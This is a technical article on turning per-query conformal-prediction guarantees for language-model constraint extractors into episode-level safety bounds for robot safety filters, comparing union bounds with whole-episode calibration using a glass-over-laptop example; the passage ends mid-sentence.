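# From per-query conformal coverage to the probability of unsafe motion over a robot's whole task

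## Queries, misses, barrier functions and the three probabilities at stake

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller proposes a command, such as a velocity for the gripper. If the command would take the robot into a forbidden region, the filter substitutes the nearest command that keeps the robot out. Otherwise, it passes the command on unchanged. Engineers have long used such filters to stop robots from hitting walls, tables and their own arms, where they could define the forbidden region geometrically beforehand.

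A household wants a robot to avoid many things that geometry alone does not reveal. For example, a depth camera registers the air above a laptop as free space, but a robot carrying a full glass should stay out of it. Since 2024, several research groups have used large language models and vision-language models (VLMs, which take images as well as text) to supply rules for these cases. A model used this way is a *constraint extractor*, one call to it is a *query*, and one complete task is an *episode*.

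Extractors make mistakes, but conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often a single answer leaves out a real constraint, say to one answer in a hundred. The laptop's owner cares about the probability that water passes over the keyboard at any point during the task, which can't be calculated from the per-answer rate by multiplication alone.

### How a model supplies constraints, and how often

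Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, worked through the laptop case on a real arm. Their system first builds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects from 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images. For each object and each spatial relation, it then asks GPT-4o several times whether holding the gripped item in that relation to the object would be unsafe, and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output is the pair (laptop, above), with a flag for caution near the laptop and a rule against tilting the cup. Ordinary code then copies the laptop's measured surface points, lifts the copy beyond the robot's reach and wraps a smooth surface around both sets of points, which makes the forbidden volume a column standing on the laptop.

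On a test set of a little over fifty constraints, asking about one pair at a time recovered 99% of the true constraints, and 60% of the constraints it produced were true. Asking for the whole list at once recovered only 78%, and only 29% of those it produced were true. The team adjusted the prompt until accuracy on its validation data was good enough, so the 99% is a tuned score and a poor predictor of the error rate in a new kitchen. High recall matters more than high precision here, because an unnecessary constraint makes the robot take a detour, while a missing one can let it ruin a laptop.

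Nothing in those scenes moved except what the robot itself moved, so all the questions could be asked before the motion began. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also queries its model first. A VLM names the single most critical obstacle for the task, an object detector locates it, and an ellipsoid around it becomes the forbidden region. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such VLM pipelines are so slow that designers typically run them only once, at the start of an episode.

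Park and colleagues also measured the effect of querying only once. Their stand-in for a once-only filter received the obstacle's true position at time zero and never updated it. When the obstacle then moved, the robot collided in 50% to 90.5% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. With their own filter, it collided in 14% to 34%. At every control step, that filter uses the attention pattern inside the robot's own policy network, rather than a separate VLM, to identify which object the policy is heading for, and it treats everything else as an obstacle. When obstacles stayed still, the once-only version did about as well overall and clearly better on the long tasks. So the case for frequent queries rests on scenes that change, where a correct answer goes out of date.

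Other designs call the model when something new happens. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), the language model runs only when a person gives a new instruction ("don't go under the standing desk"), while the cameras keep tracking the desk at a fixed rate. In a test of the parsing step, GPT-4o produced the right specification in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a VLM the current image and every instruction so far. The VLM draws boxes, which are projected onto the floor and added to the forbidden set whenever they are ready, on a separate thread from the controller.

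Other systems query at fixed intervals. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, request a new forecast every second. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, query more often, but their VLM supplies only a caution score between 0 and 1, and their system handles obstacles geometrically. The round trip averages 0.158 seconds, so each score is based on an image nine or ten control steps old. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one neural filter that takes in the camera images and the written constraint together at every time step. That design has no explicit forbidden region, so it is hard to say what would count as a missed constraint.

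The last column below is arithmetic for a task of one minute.

| System | When it calls the model | Filter rate | Calls during a 60-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Before the motion, several votes per object and relation | 45 per second | None once the arm moves |
| Hu and colleagues | Once at the start, on Park and colleagues' account | 20 per second | 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | On each new instruction | Every control step | As many as there are instructions |
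| Kim and colleagues | Every second | 50 per second | 60 |
| Chen and Chandra | Every fifth control step | 60 per second | About 720 |
| Park and colleagues | Every control step (attention read-out, no separate model) | 20 per second | 1,200 |

The rest of the argument uses a single example. A home robot has 60 seconds to carry a glass of water from the kitchen counter to the far side of a table with an open laptop on it. The true constraint is "do not carry water over the laptop", and it applies for the whole minute. The robot queries its extractor once a second, and the filter uses each answer until the next one arrives. The extractor is calibrated so that 1% of its answers omit the constraint. The 1% is assumed for the example, but one query per second is well within the published range.

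### The barrier function and the program that enforces it

To act on the rule, the filter needs it as a function of the robot's state $x$. Write $h(x)$ for the horizontal distance from the glass to the forbidden column, positive outside the column and negative inside. The safe set is then every state with $h(x) \ge 0$. Suppose the robot moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the state drifts without one, and $g$ describes what the command does. The filter accepts a command only if

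$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\gamma\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes under the command $u$. On the right, $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. (Most papers call it $\alpha$, but conformal prediction uses that letter for something else.) The function $h$ is a *control barrier function*, or CBF, if every state has a command that meets the condition. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *VLPSA*, with an extra term for safe sets that move and the requirement that the gradient of $h$ not vanish on the boundary.

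If $\gamma(h) = kh$, for example, the condition becomes $\dot h \ge -kh$, and integrating it gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-kt}$. The distance may shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, so the glass stays out. Control theorists call this property forward invariance, meaning that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. With $k = 2$ per second, a glass may approach the column at up to 60 cm/s from 30 cm away and up to 10 cm/s from 5 cm away, but a glass at the edge may not move any closer.

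Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter takes the one closest to the command $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the controller proposed:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the CBF condition.}$$

The objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very fast. Hu and colleagues report 0.356 milliseconds per step for theirs. If the controller commands 40 cm/s straight at the laptop from 5 cm away, the program reduces the glass's speed toward the laptop to 10 cm/s and leaves any sideways part of the command unchanged. Each further constraint adds one more inequality.

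Lowering the slope of $\gamma$ makes the robot more cautious. Brunke and colleagues use $\gamma(h) = h^2$ by default and $h^2/4$ near objects that call for care. Chen and Chandra's caution score adjusts the same slope, and with identical geometry their robot kept 0.405 m more clearance from a person than from a harmless object.

All of this applies only to constraints that reach the program. If one answer leaves out (laptop, above), the inequalities no longer include the column above the laptop, and the filter allows the full 40 cm/s. The safety theorem of Hu and colleagues therefore assumes that the VLM has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses it. In their simulations with translation-only commands, the robot collided in 22.1% of episodes with the filter and 81.3% without it. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception: wrong obstacles, inaccurate positions,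 and a clean-up step that trimmed the measured points and made the obstacle look smaller than it was. Some collisions also came from parts of the arm that the filter did not constrain.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses the missing constraint. Suppose the extractor attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every candidate constraint, such as (laptop, above) or (book, under). The method uses $n$ calibration scenes in which a person has written down the true constraint, and which played no part in building or tuning the extractor. Each scene gets a *nonconformity score*, which measures how wrong the extractor was. A suitable score is 1 minus the confidence the extractor gave to the true constraint. This is near 0 when the extractor was right and confident, and near 1 when it gave the true constraint almost no confidence.

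Now choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and set the threshold $\hat q$ to the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 999 scenes and $\alpha = 0.01$ the rank is 990, so nine calibration scores lie above the threshold. At run time the calibrated answer consists of every candidate whose own score is at most $\hat q$, and the filter enforces them all. A *miss* is a query whose calibrated answer fails to contain the true constraint.

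If the new query is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration cases, the score of its true constraint is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ scores. The score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is $k$ or less, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. This is at least $1-\alpha$ because $k$ is rounded up, and ties can only raise it. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the extractor, but a poor extractor leads to a high threshold and a long list of mostly pointless constraints, which leave the robot hardly able to move. Too little data has the same effect. With fewer than 99 scenes, a 1% miss rate requires a rank greater than $n$, so the threshold is infinite by convention and every candidate is included.

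The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones is called *exchangeability*. It means that reordering the calibration and test cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, but calibration scenes photographed in bright show kitchens and a test in a dim flat do not. If the calibration scenes come from many different homes at random moments, a single random query in a new home may well be exchangeable with them. The sixty successive queries of a 60-second task in that home, however, all show the same table in the same light, so they are not sixty more draws of the same kind. The guarantee applies to each query taken alone and does not specify how errors on different queries are correlated.

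The 1% is also an average over calibration sets, and a particular set can give a higher miss rate. With 99 calibration scenes, the threshold is the largest score. If the scores are independent and continuous, the true miss rate exceeds 2% whenever all 99 fall in the lower 98% of the distribution, which has probability $0.98^{99}$, about 13.5%. Calibrating on more scenes reduces this risk.

Adding more scenes does not remove the second kind of averaging, which is over test cases. Suppose the extractor misses 0.1% of the time in nine kitchens out of ten and 9.1% of the time in the tenth, where the afternoon sun falls on the screen. The overall miss rate is 1%, so the guarantee holds, but the rate in the sunny kitchen is about nine times as high. Statisticians call such coverage marginal, and Kim and colleagues warn that their own bound also does not hold conditional on a scene.

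### Three probabilities

Three quantities are now in play, and papers in this area do not always keep them apart.

The *per-query miss rate*, which split conformal prediction bounds, is the probability that a single query is a miss. The *episode miss probability* is the probability that an episode contains at least one miss. It is at least as high as the miss rate of any query in the episode, because a miss on that query is also a miss in the episode. The *unsafe-motion probability* is the probability that the robot violates a true constraint at any time in the episode. It can be higher or lower than either of the other two.

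A two-second task illustrates this. The robot makes two queries, one each second, and each is independently a miss with probability 1%, so the episode miss probability is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. Whatever the extractor returns, the controller's intended route never crosses the laptop in the first second and crosses it in the second in half of all episodes. If the filter perfectly enforces every constraint it receives, water passes over the keyboard only when the second query is a miss and the route crosses the laptop, which has probability 0.5%. That is half the per-query miss rate and about a quarter of the episode miss probability, because most misses occur when the glass is elsewhere or not heading for the laptop.

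Suppose the queries stay the same, but in 3% of episodes, independently of everything else, the arm overshoots its command and swings the glass across the column even though the constraint is in force. With the extractor and its calibration unchanged, the probability of unsafe motion is now $1 - 0.995 \times 0.97$, about 3.5%, well above both of the other probabilities.

For the robot with the 60-second task, a calibrated 1% miss rate per query determines neither the episode miss probability nor the unsafe-motion probability. The episode miss probability depends on how the misses are spread over sixty queries of the same table. The probability of unsafe motion, here water over the keyboard, also depends on where the glass is and where it is heading when a miss occurs, and on how closely the arm follows the filter the rest of the time.

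## First position: add up the per-query error rates

The simplest way to bound the probability of a miss during an episode is to add up the per-query miss rates. The robot carrying the glass of water makes sixty queries per episode, each with at most a 1% chance of a miss, so the chance of at least one miss in an episode is at most 60%. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. When statisticians use it to divide up an error allowance, they call the procedure the Bonferroni correction.

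For the proof, let $N$ be the number of misses in an episode of $M$ queries, and let $p_i$ be the miss rate of query $i$. $N$ is at least 1 if any miss occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average cannot be smaller than the probability of a miss:

$$P(N \ge 1)\;\le\; E[N] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \;\le\; M\alpha.$$

The middle equality holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the terms are dependent. The bound therefore holds even if all sixty answers involve the same model, table and lighting.

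The bound also works with components that somebody else has already calibrated. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a chain in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then names the type of attack. The stages may come from different vendors and log only whether each answer passed or failed, so nobody can recalibrate them together. When joint calibration is possible, Li prefers it. The union bound needs only one error rate per stage, however it was obtained. Li tested it with two stages at 5% each, on six models and two datasets. On average, at least one stage missed the truth in 7.3% of cases, against a bound of 10%. One of the twelve combinations of model and dataset reached 10.6%, which Li attributes to ordinary calibration noise.

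A robot designer can also add the probabilities of different kinds of failure. If an episode contains a miss with probability at most 5%, the arm overshoots into the column in 3% of episodes, and nothing else can carry the glass over the laptop, then the probability of unsafe motion is at most 8%.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used per-step error rates to bound the probability that a robot comes too close to a pedestrian during a mission. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions, and the nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and the true position. For each of the $T$ time steps, they calibrate a radius that this error exceeds with probability at most $\delta/T$. By the union bound, the errors at all $T$ steps stay within their radii with probability at least $1-\delta$. The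 planner then keeps the robot's distance from each predicted position at least as large as the safety distance plus that step's radius. If it finds such a plan at the start, the robot keeps the safety distance throughout the mission with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the robot's movements don't change how the pedestrians walk. Lindemann and colleagues also concede that the radii for distant steps can become so large that no plan exists.

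Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, used the same $\delta/T$ for a safety filter around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their filter is a neural network that learned to keep the robot outside the radii through a training penalty for entering them. The union bound covers the radii, but nothing guarantees that any individual command from the network will keep the robot outside them.

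### What a 1% rate allows

If each of the sixty queries has exactly a 1% chance of being a miss, an episode contains 0.6 misses on average. The probability that an episode contains at least one miss depends on how the misses are spread across episodes.

At one extreme, all the misses fall in the same episodes: the extractor omits the laptop constraint on all sixty queries in one episode out of a hundred, and never in the other ninety-nine. The episode miss probability is then 1%, the lowest possible value. At the other extreme, no two misses fall in the same episode. Each of the sixty queries misses in a different 1% of episodes, so 60% of episodes contain exactly one miss. If the misses are independent, the probability is $1-0.99^{60}$, or 45%.

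Every value between 1% and 60% is possible, since a population of robots could mix the two extremes in any proportion. The position within the range depends on a single quantity:

$$P(N\ge 1) \;=\; \frac{E[N]}{E[N \mid N \ge 1]} \;=\; \frac{0.6}{\text{average number of misses in an episode that has any}}.$$

Calibration on single queries supplies the numerator and leaves the denominator open.

It is tempting to use the 45% as a bound, on the grounds that real errors surely tend to come together. The product bound makes this precise. By the chain rule, the probability of an episode without a miss is the product, over all queries, of the probability that the query is not a miss given that none of the earlier ones was. If each of those conditional miss rates is at most $\alpha$, then

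$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; 1-(1-\alpha)^M.$$

Independence satisfies the condition, but so does any process in which the next query's miss rate, given no misses so far, never exceeds $\alpha$. Split conformal prediction doesn't ensure this, as Li notes, because its guarantee averages over all episodes, including those that have already had a miss. The condition fails, for example, in the case where no episode has more than one miss. Before the sixtieth query, 59% of episodes have had their miss and 41% have had none. The sixtieth query is a miss in 1% of all episodes, all of them among that 41%, so its miss rate given no earlier miss is 1/41, or 2.4%. Li also derives the product bound from a strong form of positive dependence among the errors, but a designer would have to establish that dependence separately.

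Assuming independence barely tightens the bound when the bound is small enough to be useful. With a per-query miss rate of 0.083%, the sum over sixty queries is 5%, and the product bound, which assumes independence, is 4.88%. At rates like these, independence is nearly the worst case, and the episode miss probability can be well below the sum only if the misses are concentrated in a few episodes.

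### Dividing a 5% budget

A bound of 60% is no use to the laptop's owner. A designer would start from an acceptable episode miss probability $\delta$, say 5%, and divide it equally among the queries. With 60 queries, each gets $0.05/60$, about 0.083%, or one in 1,200.

Calibration data set a floor on such rates, because with $n$ calibration scenes the conformal threshold is finite only if $n+1 \ge 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=\delta/M$ this becomes

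$$n \;\ge\; \frac{M}{\delta}-1,$$

so the home robot needs at least 1,199 calibration scenes. With fewer, the filter has to enforce every candidate constraint. The table gives the minimum for a one-minute task at several calling rates.

| Queries per episode | Budget per query for 5% | Fewest scenes for 5% | Fewest scenes for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 99 |
| 60 (one per second) | 0.083% | 1,199 | 5,999 |
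| 720 (twelve per second) | 0.0069% | 14,399 | 71,999 |
| 1,200 (twenty per second) | 0.0042% | 23,999 | 119,999 |

A person has to label each of these scenes. If a designer could justify the product bound, it would lower the number of scenes from 1,199 to 1,170.

A calibration set of 1,199 scenes is just large enough, but the threshold is then the largest score in the set, so a single odd scene determines it. If the extractor gave the true constraint a confidence of 0.002 in that scene, the filter will enforce every candidate with a confidence of 0.002 or more in every kitchen.

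All sixty queries also share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set raises all sixty miss rates. With 1,199 calibration scenes and independent, continuous scores, the true per-query miss rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding twice its budget, in which case the sixty rates add up to more than 10%. As Li points out, the sum bounds the average risk over calibrations, but not the risk of a particular deployed system.

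The shares need not be equal. Any division with the same total gives the same union bound, and Li shows that equal shares are best only for the product bound. A designer can therefore choose the shares on practical grounds. The smallest share that gives a finite threshold is $1/(n+1)$, so at most $\delta(n+1)$ queries can have a finite threshold. With 999 scenes and a 5% budget, fifty of the sixty queries can. For the other ten, the robot must enforce the full candidate list, which uses none of the budget provided that the list contains the true constraint. The designer could assign those ten to the seconds when the robot is still gripping the glass at the counter and unnecessary constraints hardly slow it down.

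The designer has to fix the shares before the episode begins. If the robot gave a query a larger share whenever the scene looked easy, it would be choosing the threshold after seeing the test case, and coverage at each fixed level does not imply coverage at a level chosen that way.

If nobody knows how long the task will last, the shares can follow a series with a finite sum. One choice is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\delta}{i(i+1)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i(i+1)} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac1i-\frac1{i+1}\right) = 1.$$

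Whenever the robot stops, the shares used so far add up to less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first query gets 2.5% and the sixtieth gets 0.0014%, which requires 73,199 calibration scenes for a finite threshold. With only 1,199 scenes, the thresholds are finite for the first seven queries, and from the eighth second onward the filter enforces everything. Other series spread the budget differently, but all allow at most $\delta(n+1)$ finite thresholds, so no fixed calibration set can support an endless task in this way. A time limit greatly reduces the number of scenes needed. A robot that always stops after two minutes makes at most 120 queries, for which 2,399 scenes are enough.

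Some errors need only one share for the whole episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the risk of a simulated car in blocks of time. In his model the car can go wrong in two ways. Its estimate of the traffic context (how dense or aggressive the traffic is) can miss the truth with probability at most $a$, and its forecast of the clearance to other vehicles can be too optimistic at any one step with probability at most $q$. Over a block of $n$ steps the union bound gives $a+nq$, and over $T$ steps it gives

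$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{n}\right\rceil (a+nq).$$

With $a=1\%$, $q=0.1\%$ and blocks of ten steps, each block contributes 2%, so sixty steps add up to 12%. But in this model the context stays the same for a whole episode, and the car estimates it only once, at the start. A wrong estimate is therefore a single event, and counting it once gives $1\% + 60\times 0.1\%$, or 7%. Both figures assume calibrated forecasts and a filter that always finds an action satisfying them. When the filter finds none, the car falls back on braking in its lane, which the theorem does not cover.

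### When the number of queries varies

The 1% miss rate may hold only on average over the seconds of a task. The extractor might miss 5% of the time during the ten seconds when the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the laptop, and 0.2% of the time during the other fifty. The average over the sixty queries would still be 1%.

The average rate is enough for the union bound, as long as the number of queries is fixed. The bound depends only on the sum of the rates, which is sixty times the average, or 0.6, regardless of which seconds contribute most. But the lower end of the range changes, because an episode now contains a miss with probability at least 5%.

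The argument fails when the robot queries more often in scenes where the extractor is worse. Suppose that in nine kitchens out of ten the robot makes 40 queries and the extractor never misses. The tenth kitchen is cluttered, so the robot queries four times a second, 240 times in all, and 0.83% of the answers are misses. A designer who calibrates on one random moment from each episode finds a miss rate of 0.083%, multiplies it by the average of 60 queries per episode, and reports a 5% bound. But an episode in the cluttered kitchen contains two misses on average. If misses are independent, 87% of those episodes contain at least one, so 8.7% of all episodes do.

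The union bound itself is intact, since the expected number of misses is 0.2 per episode and 8.7% is well below that. The mistake was to multiply two averages. Writing $R$ for the miss rate within an episode,

$$E[N] = E[M R] = E[M]\,E[R] + \mathrm{Cov}(M,R),$$

and in this example the covariance is 0.15, three times the product of the averages. Robots that query at fixed intervals on tasks of fixed length don't have this problem. Systems that respond to events may well have it. In the design of Feng and colleagues the language model runs on each new instruction, and people probably give more instructions in scenes that the robot keeps getting wrong.

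The designer can repair the calculation in two ways. The first is to draw calibration examples from the pooled log of all queries, so that an episode with 240 queries is six times as likely to supply an example as one with 40. The calibrated rate then bounds $E[N]/E[M]$, and multiplying it by the average number of queries is correct. In the example, the pooled miss rate is 0.33%, four times the per-query budget, so calibration would tighten the threshold. This works only if the robot queries in deployment as it did when it recorded the log. The second is to keep drawing one random moment per episode and multiply the calibrated rate by the largest number of queries the robot is allowed to make. With a cap of 240, a 5% budget for the whole task leaves 0.021% per query, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 4,799 scenes.

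### Filters that guarantee only a single step

Several published filters bound only the per-step error rate. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) simulates a robot that balances on a ball and steers around moving obstacles. The robot plans 25 steps ahead, ten times a second, and enlarges each predicted obstacle by a conformal radius that fails at any one step with probability at most 10%. The paper notes that dividing the 10% by 25 would cover a whole plan but require larger radii, and it doesn't make this correction. The radii already reach 61 cm for the last step of the plan. In 30 random runs, adding the radii reduced the number with a collision from seven to none. In a single 90-second run among three obstacles, the robot still hit one, and the paper explains that its coverage holds per step and per obstacle, not over a run.

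A guarantee for that run would have required a much larger calibration set. The run contains 900 planning instants, so even one prediction per obstacle at each instant gives 2,700 predictions that could fail. Dividing a total failure probability of 10% equally among them would take at least 26,999 calibration scores. Vu and Nguyen had 4,000, taken from 200 recorded trajectories.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, built a barrier-function filter for a robot that interacts with people. They set an extra safety margin in the barrier condition using conformal risk control, which is related to conformal prediction but bounds an average loss instead of a miss rate. The resulting theorem covers one time step. One of its lemmas starts from a safe state and uses the probability conditional on everything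 that has happened so far, which is the form the product bound needs. But the calibration meant to supply this probability controls only an average, with an additional term for non-exchangeable data, so the per-step bounds can't be multiplied together.

Gonzales and colleagues appear to aim for about 99% safety per step. In a run of 80 steps with one person, a 1% failure rate per step means that anywhere from 1% to 80% of runs could contain a violation. They observed violations of the safety constraint in 15% of these runs and collisions in 2%, compared with 57% and 16% for a plain barrier filter. In crowds, they observed violations in 53.2% of runs and collisions in 3%, compared with 81.4% and 38.8% for the plain filter. The margin clearly helps, but a user who took "99% safe" to describe the whole run would have been wrong in both settings.

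## Second position: calibrate on whole episodes

Calibration on single queries doesn't show how the misses are spread across episodes, so the union bound has to cover the worst case. A designer who records whole episodes doesn't have to assume anything about the spread, because the recordings reflect it. The designer treats the sixty queries of one task as a single data point with one score, then applies split conformal prediction to episodes instead of queries.

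The score is the worst error in the episode. Let $s_i$ be the nonconformity score of query $i$, as before 1 minus the confidence in the true constraint. The episode score is

$$S = \max_{1 \le i \le M} s_i.$$

If the extractor gives the laptop constraint 90% confidence on fifty-nine queries and 20% on one, the episode's score $S$ is 0.8. The designer computes $S$ for $n$ recorded episodes and sets the threshold $\hat q$ to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest score, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a miss in an episode.

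The proof is short. If the new episode is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the ranking argument for single queries applies to episode scores as well, so the new episode's score is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The largest of sixty numbers is at most $\hat q$ exactly when all sixty are. Therefore

$$P(N \ge 1) \;=\; P(S > \hat q) \;\le\; \delta.$$

This argument allows any dependence among the sixty scores. Exchangeability now has to hold between episodes rather than between queries about the same table. This is plausible if the recordings come from many homes and the filter behaves in deployment as it did when they were made. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every list of constraints that the filter receives during the task is complete, which is the premise needed for a barrier-function guarantee over the whole task.

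### Building the sets as the queries arrive

The guarantee concerns a sequence of sixty answers, but the filter needs its constraints in the first second, when fifty-nine of the images don't exist yet. The solution is to use the same $\hat q$ at every query. Write $s_i(c)$ for the score that candidate $c$ would have at query $i$ if it were the true constraint, and let the calibrated answer $C_i$ contain every candidate with $s_i(c) \le \hat q$. Then

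$$\Big\{(c_1,\dots,c_M) : \max_i s_i(c_i) \le \hat q\Big\} \;=\; C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_M,$$

because a maximum is below the threshold exactly when each of its terms is. The sets that the robot builds one at a time, from the images it has so far, together form the set for the whole sequence.

This construction comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), who considered the union bound of Lindemann and colleagues too conservative. Their system, KnowNo, is a planner rather than a safety filter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The calibration sequences assume that the robot acted correctly at every earlier step. In deployment, this is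 true up to the first miss if the person answers faithfully.

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a real arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been told. Against a target of 75%, the plan was correct in 76% of 50 trials and the arm completed the task in 74%. The sets averaged 1.72 options, and the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. When it never asked, 41% of plans were correct. A simpler method, which adds options until their raw probabilities reach a fixed total, averaged 2.04 options per set and needed help at 72% of steps to reach the same 76%.

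Asking for help in nine trials out of ten is a lot for a 75% success rate. A safety filter would enforce every candidate in the set instead of asking for help, so its drawback would be unnecessary constraints. At 1.72 candidates per query, there would be fewer than one of these at a time on average, though a 95% target would make the sets larger.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots. In its planner, S-ATLAS, the robots take turns choosing among 28 actions, and each sees what the others have already decided. Each mission's score is the worst over all robots and time steps, so a mission with fifteen robots is still one data point. The tests covered 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots, using 30 calibration sequences for each mission and GPT-3.5 as the language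 model. For a target of 90%, 94.59% of the plans were correct, and for 95%, 96.57% were. These rates apply only to the plans and assume that the robots carry out every action without error.

S-ATLAS needed far less help than KnowNo. At the 90% target, it asked for help in 4.44% of decisions and narrowed the choice to a single action in the rest. At the 95% target, it asked in 8.1%. The help rate depends heavily on the model. At the same two targets, it rose to 8.9% and 15.6% with Llama 3-8b, and to 25% and 40% with the older Llama 2-7b.

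The number of options matters too. Wang and colleagues compared S-ATLAS with a version of KnowNo that chooses jointly for two robots from $28^2 = 784$ combinations. With Llama 3-8b and a 90% target, the joint version needed help in 30% of cases and S-ATLAS in 8%. A constraint extractor that scores every pair of object and spatial relation also has many candidates, so its prediction sets may grow in a cluttered kitchen.

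*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) is the closest of these systems to a constraint extractor, because it calibrates a vision-language model (VLM) that the robot calls several times per task. The robot samples ten possible motions, a learned simulator predicts their outcomes, and the VLM describes each outcome in words. The VLM then rates the descriptions, along with the option "none of the above", against the user's instruction. This happens twice when the robot puts a cup in a bin and three times when it inserts a block into a hole. The team calibrated on 80 scenarios, half of them with ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", and tested on 40, with a target of 85%.

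Yuan and colleagues report coverage of at least 85% in simulation and on both real tasks. They wanted sets of two options for ambiguous instructions and one for clear ones, and found that set size depended heavily on how they obtained the probabilities. Having the model reason step by step before rating the options led to clarifying questions in nearly 100% of cases. Their own method, which first asks the model what the user might have meant, struck the best balance. In the cup task, a robot that used this method and could ask clarifying questions succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with clear instructions and 13 of 20 with ambiguous ones. When people could also correct the robot's motions, they intervened in about 6% of time steps in the cup task and 5% in the block task, counting each question as one step.

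The theorem guarantees coverage only for each call separately, but its proof establishes a stronger result. With probability at least 85%, the worst score in the sequence is below the threshold, so the two or three calls in the sequence are all covered together.

Their score also differs from KnowNo's when several options are acceptable. Ren and colleagues score only the acceptable option with the highest confidence, since a robot fetching a soda needs just one acceptable soda. Yuan and colleagues score the one with the lowest confidence, so that the set contains all of them. A filter needs the second kind of score, because if a laptop and a phone are both on the table, a set that contains only the laptop constraint leaves the phone unprotected. So $s_i$ should be the highest nonconformity score among all constraints that are true at query $i$.

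### Nineteen episodes for a 5% budget

The condition for a finite threshold is the same as for single queries, with episodes in place of scenes:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\delta} - 1.$$

For an episode miss probability of 5%, the designer needs at least 19 recorded episodes, however many queries each contains. The union bound would instead require 23,999 scenes for a robot that queried twenty times a second. For a miss probability of 1%, 99 episodes are enough.

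The saving in labels is much smaller. Nineteen episodes of sixty queries contain 1,140 images, and a person has to determine the true constraint in each, while the union bound needs 1,199 labeled images. In general, the two methods need $M/\delta - M$ and $M/\delta - 1$ labels, so calibrating on whole episodes always saves $M-1$.

Calibrating on whole episodes saves the designer visits, because the 1,140 images come from nineteen episodes, while the 1,199 scenes should come from about as many episodes as there are scenes. The images are also quicker to label, since a person who has seen the laptop in the first image only has to check that it is still there in the next fifty-nine. Ren and colleagues report that labelling took about 4 hours for 400 multi-step examples and 1.5 hours in their single-step settings, so a sequence took longer than a single question but not many times longer. However,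 their sequences were short, and labelling a minute of changing constraints would take more work.

Nineteen episodes is the minimum, just as 1,199 scenes were for the union bound. The threshold is then the worst score among all 1,140 queries, and there is a 13.5% chance that the true episode miss probability exceeds 10%. With 99 episodes, the threshold is the 95th-lowest episode score, so four episodes can score above it, but the designer has to label 5,940 images.

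The tests of S-ATLAS had the same weakness. With 30 sequences and a 95% target, the rank is 30, so the highest score again sets the threshold. If the scores are continuous, the average coverage should be 30/31, or 96.8%, and Wang and colleagues measured 96.57%. At the 90% target, the same calculation gives 90.3%, but they measured 94.59%. With only 110 test missions, chance could explain that gap. They also drew new calibration sequences for each test mission, which a household robot could hardly do before every task.

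### What a shared threshold costs

A single threshold has to be high enough for the hardest second of the task, but the filter uses it throughout. If the robot's arm blocks the view of the laptop for ten seconds in each episode, the worst score will nearly always come from those ten seconds. With a threshold of 0.99, the filter enforces every candidate with at least 1% confidence, even during the other fifty seconds, when the extractor has a clear view of the table.

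The designer can correct this by scaling the scores. Let $w_i$ be a typical high score for a query made under the conditions of query $i$, and use

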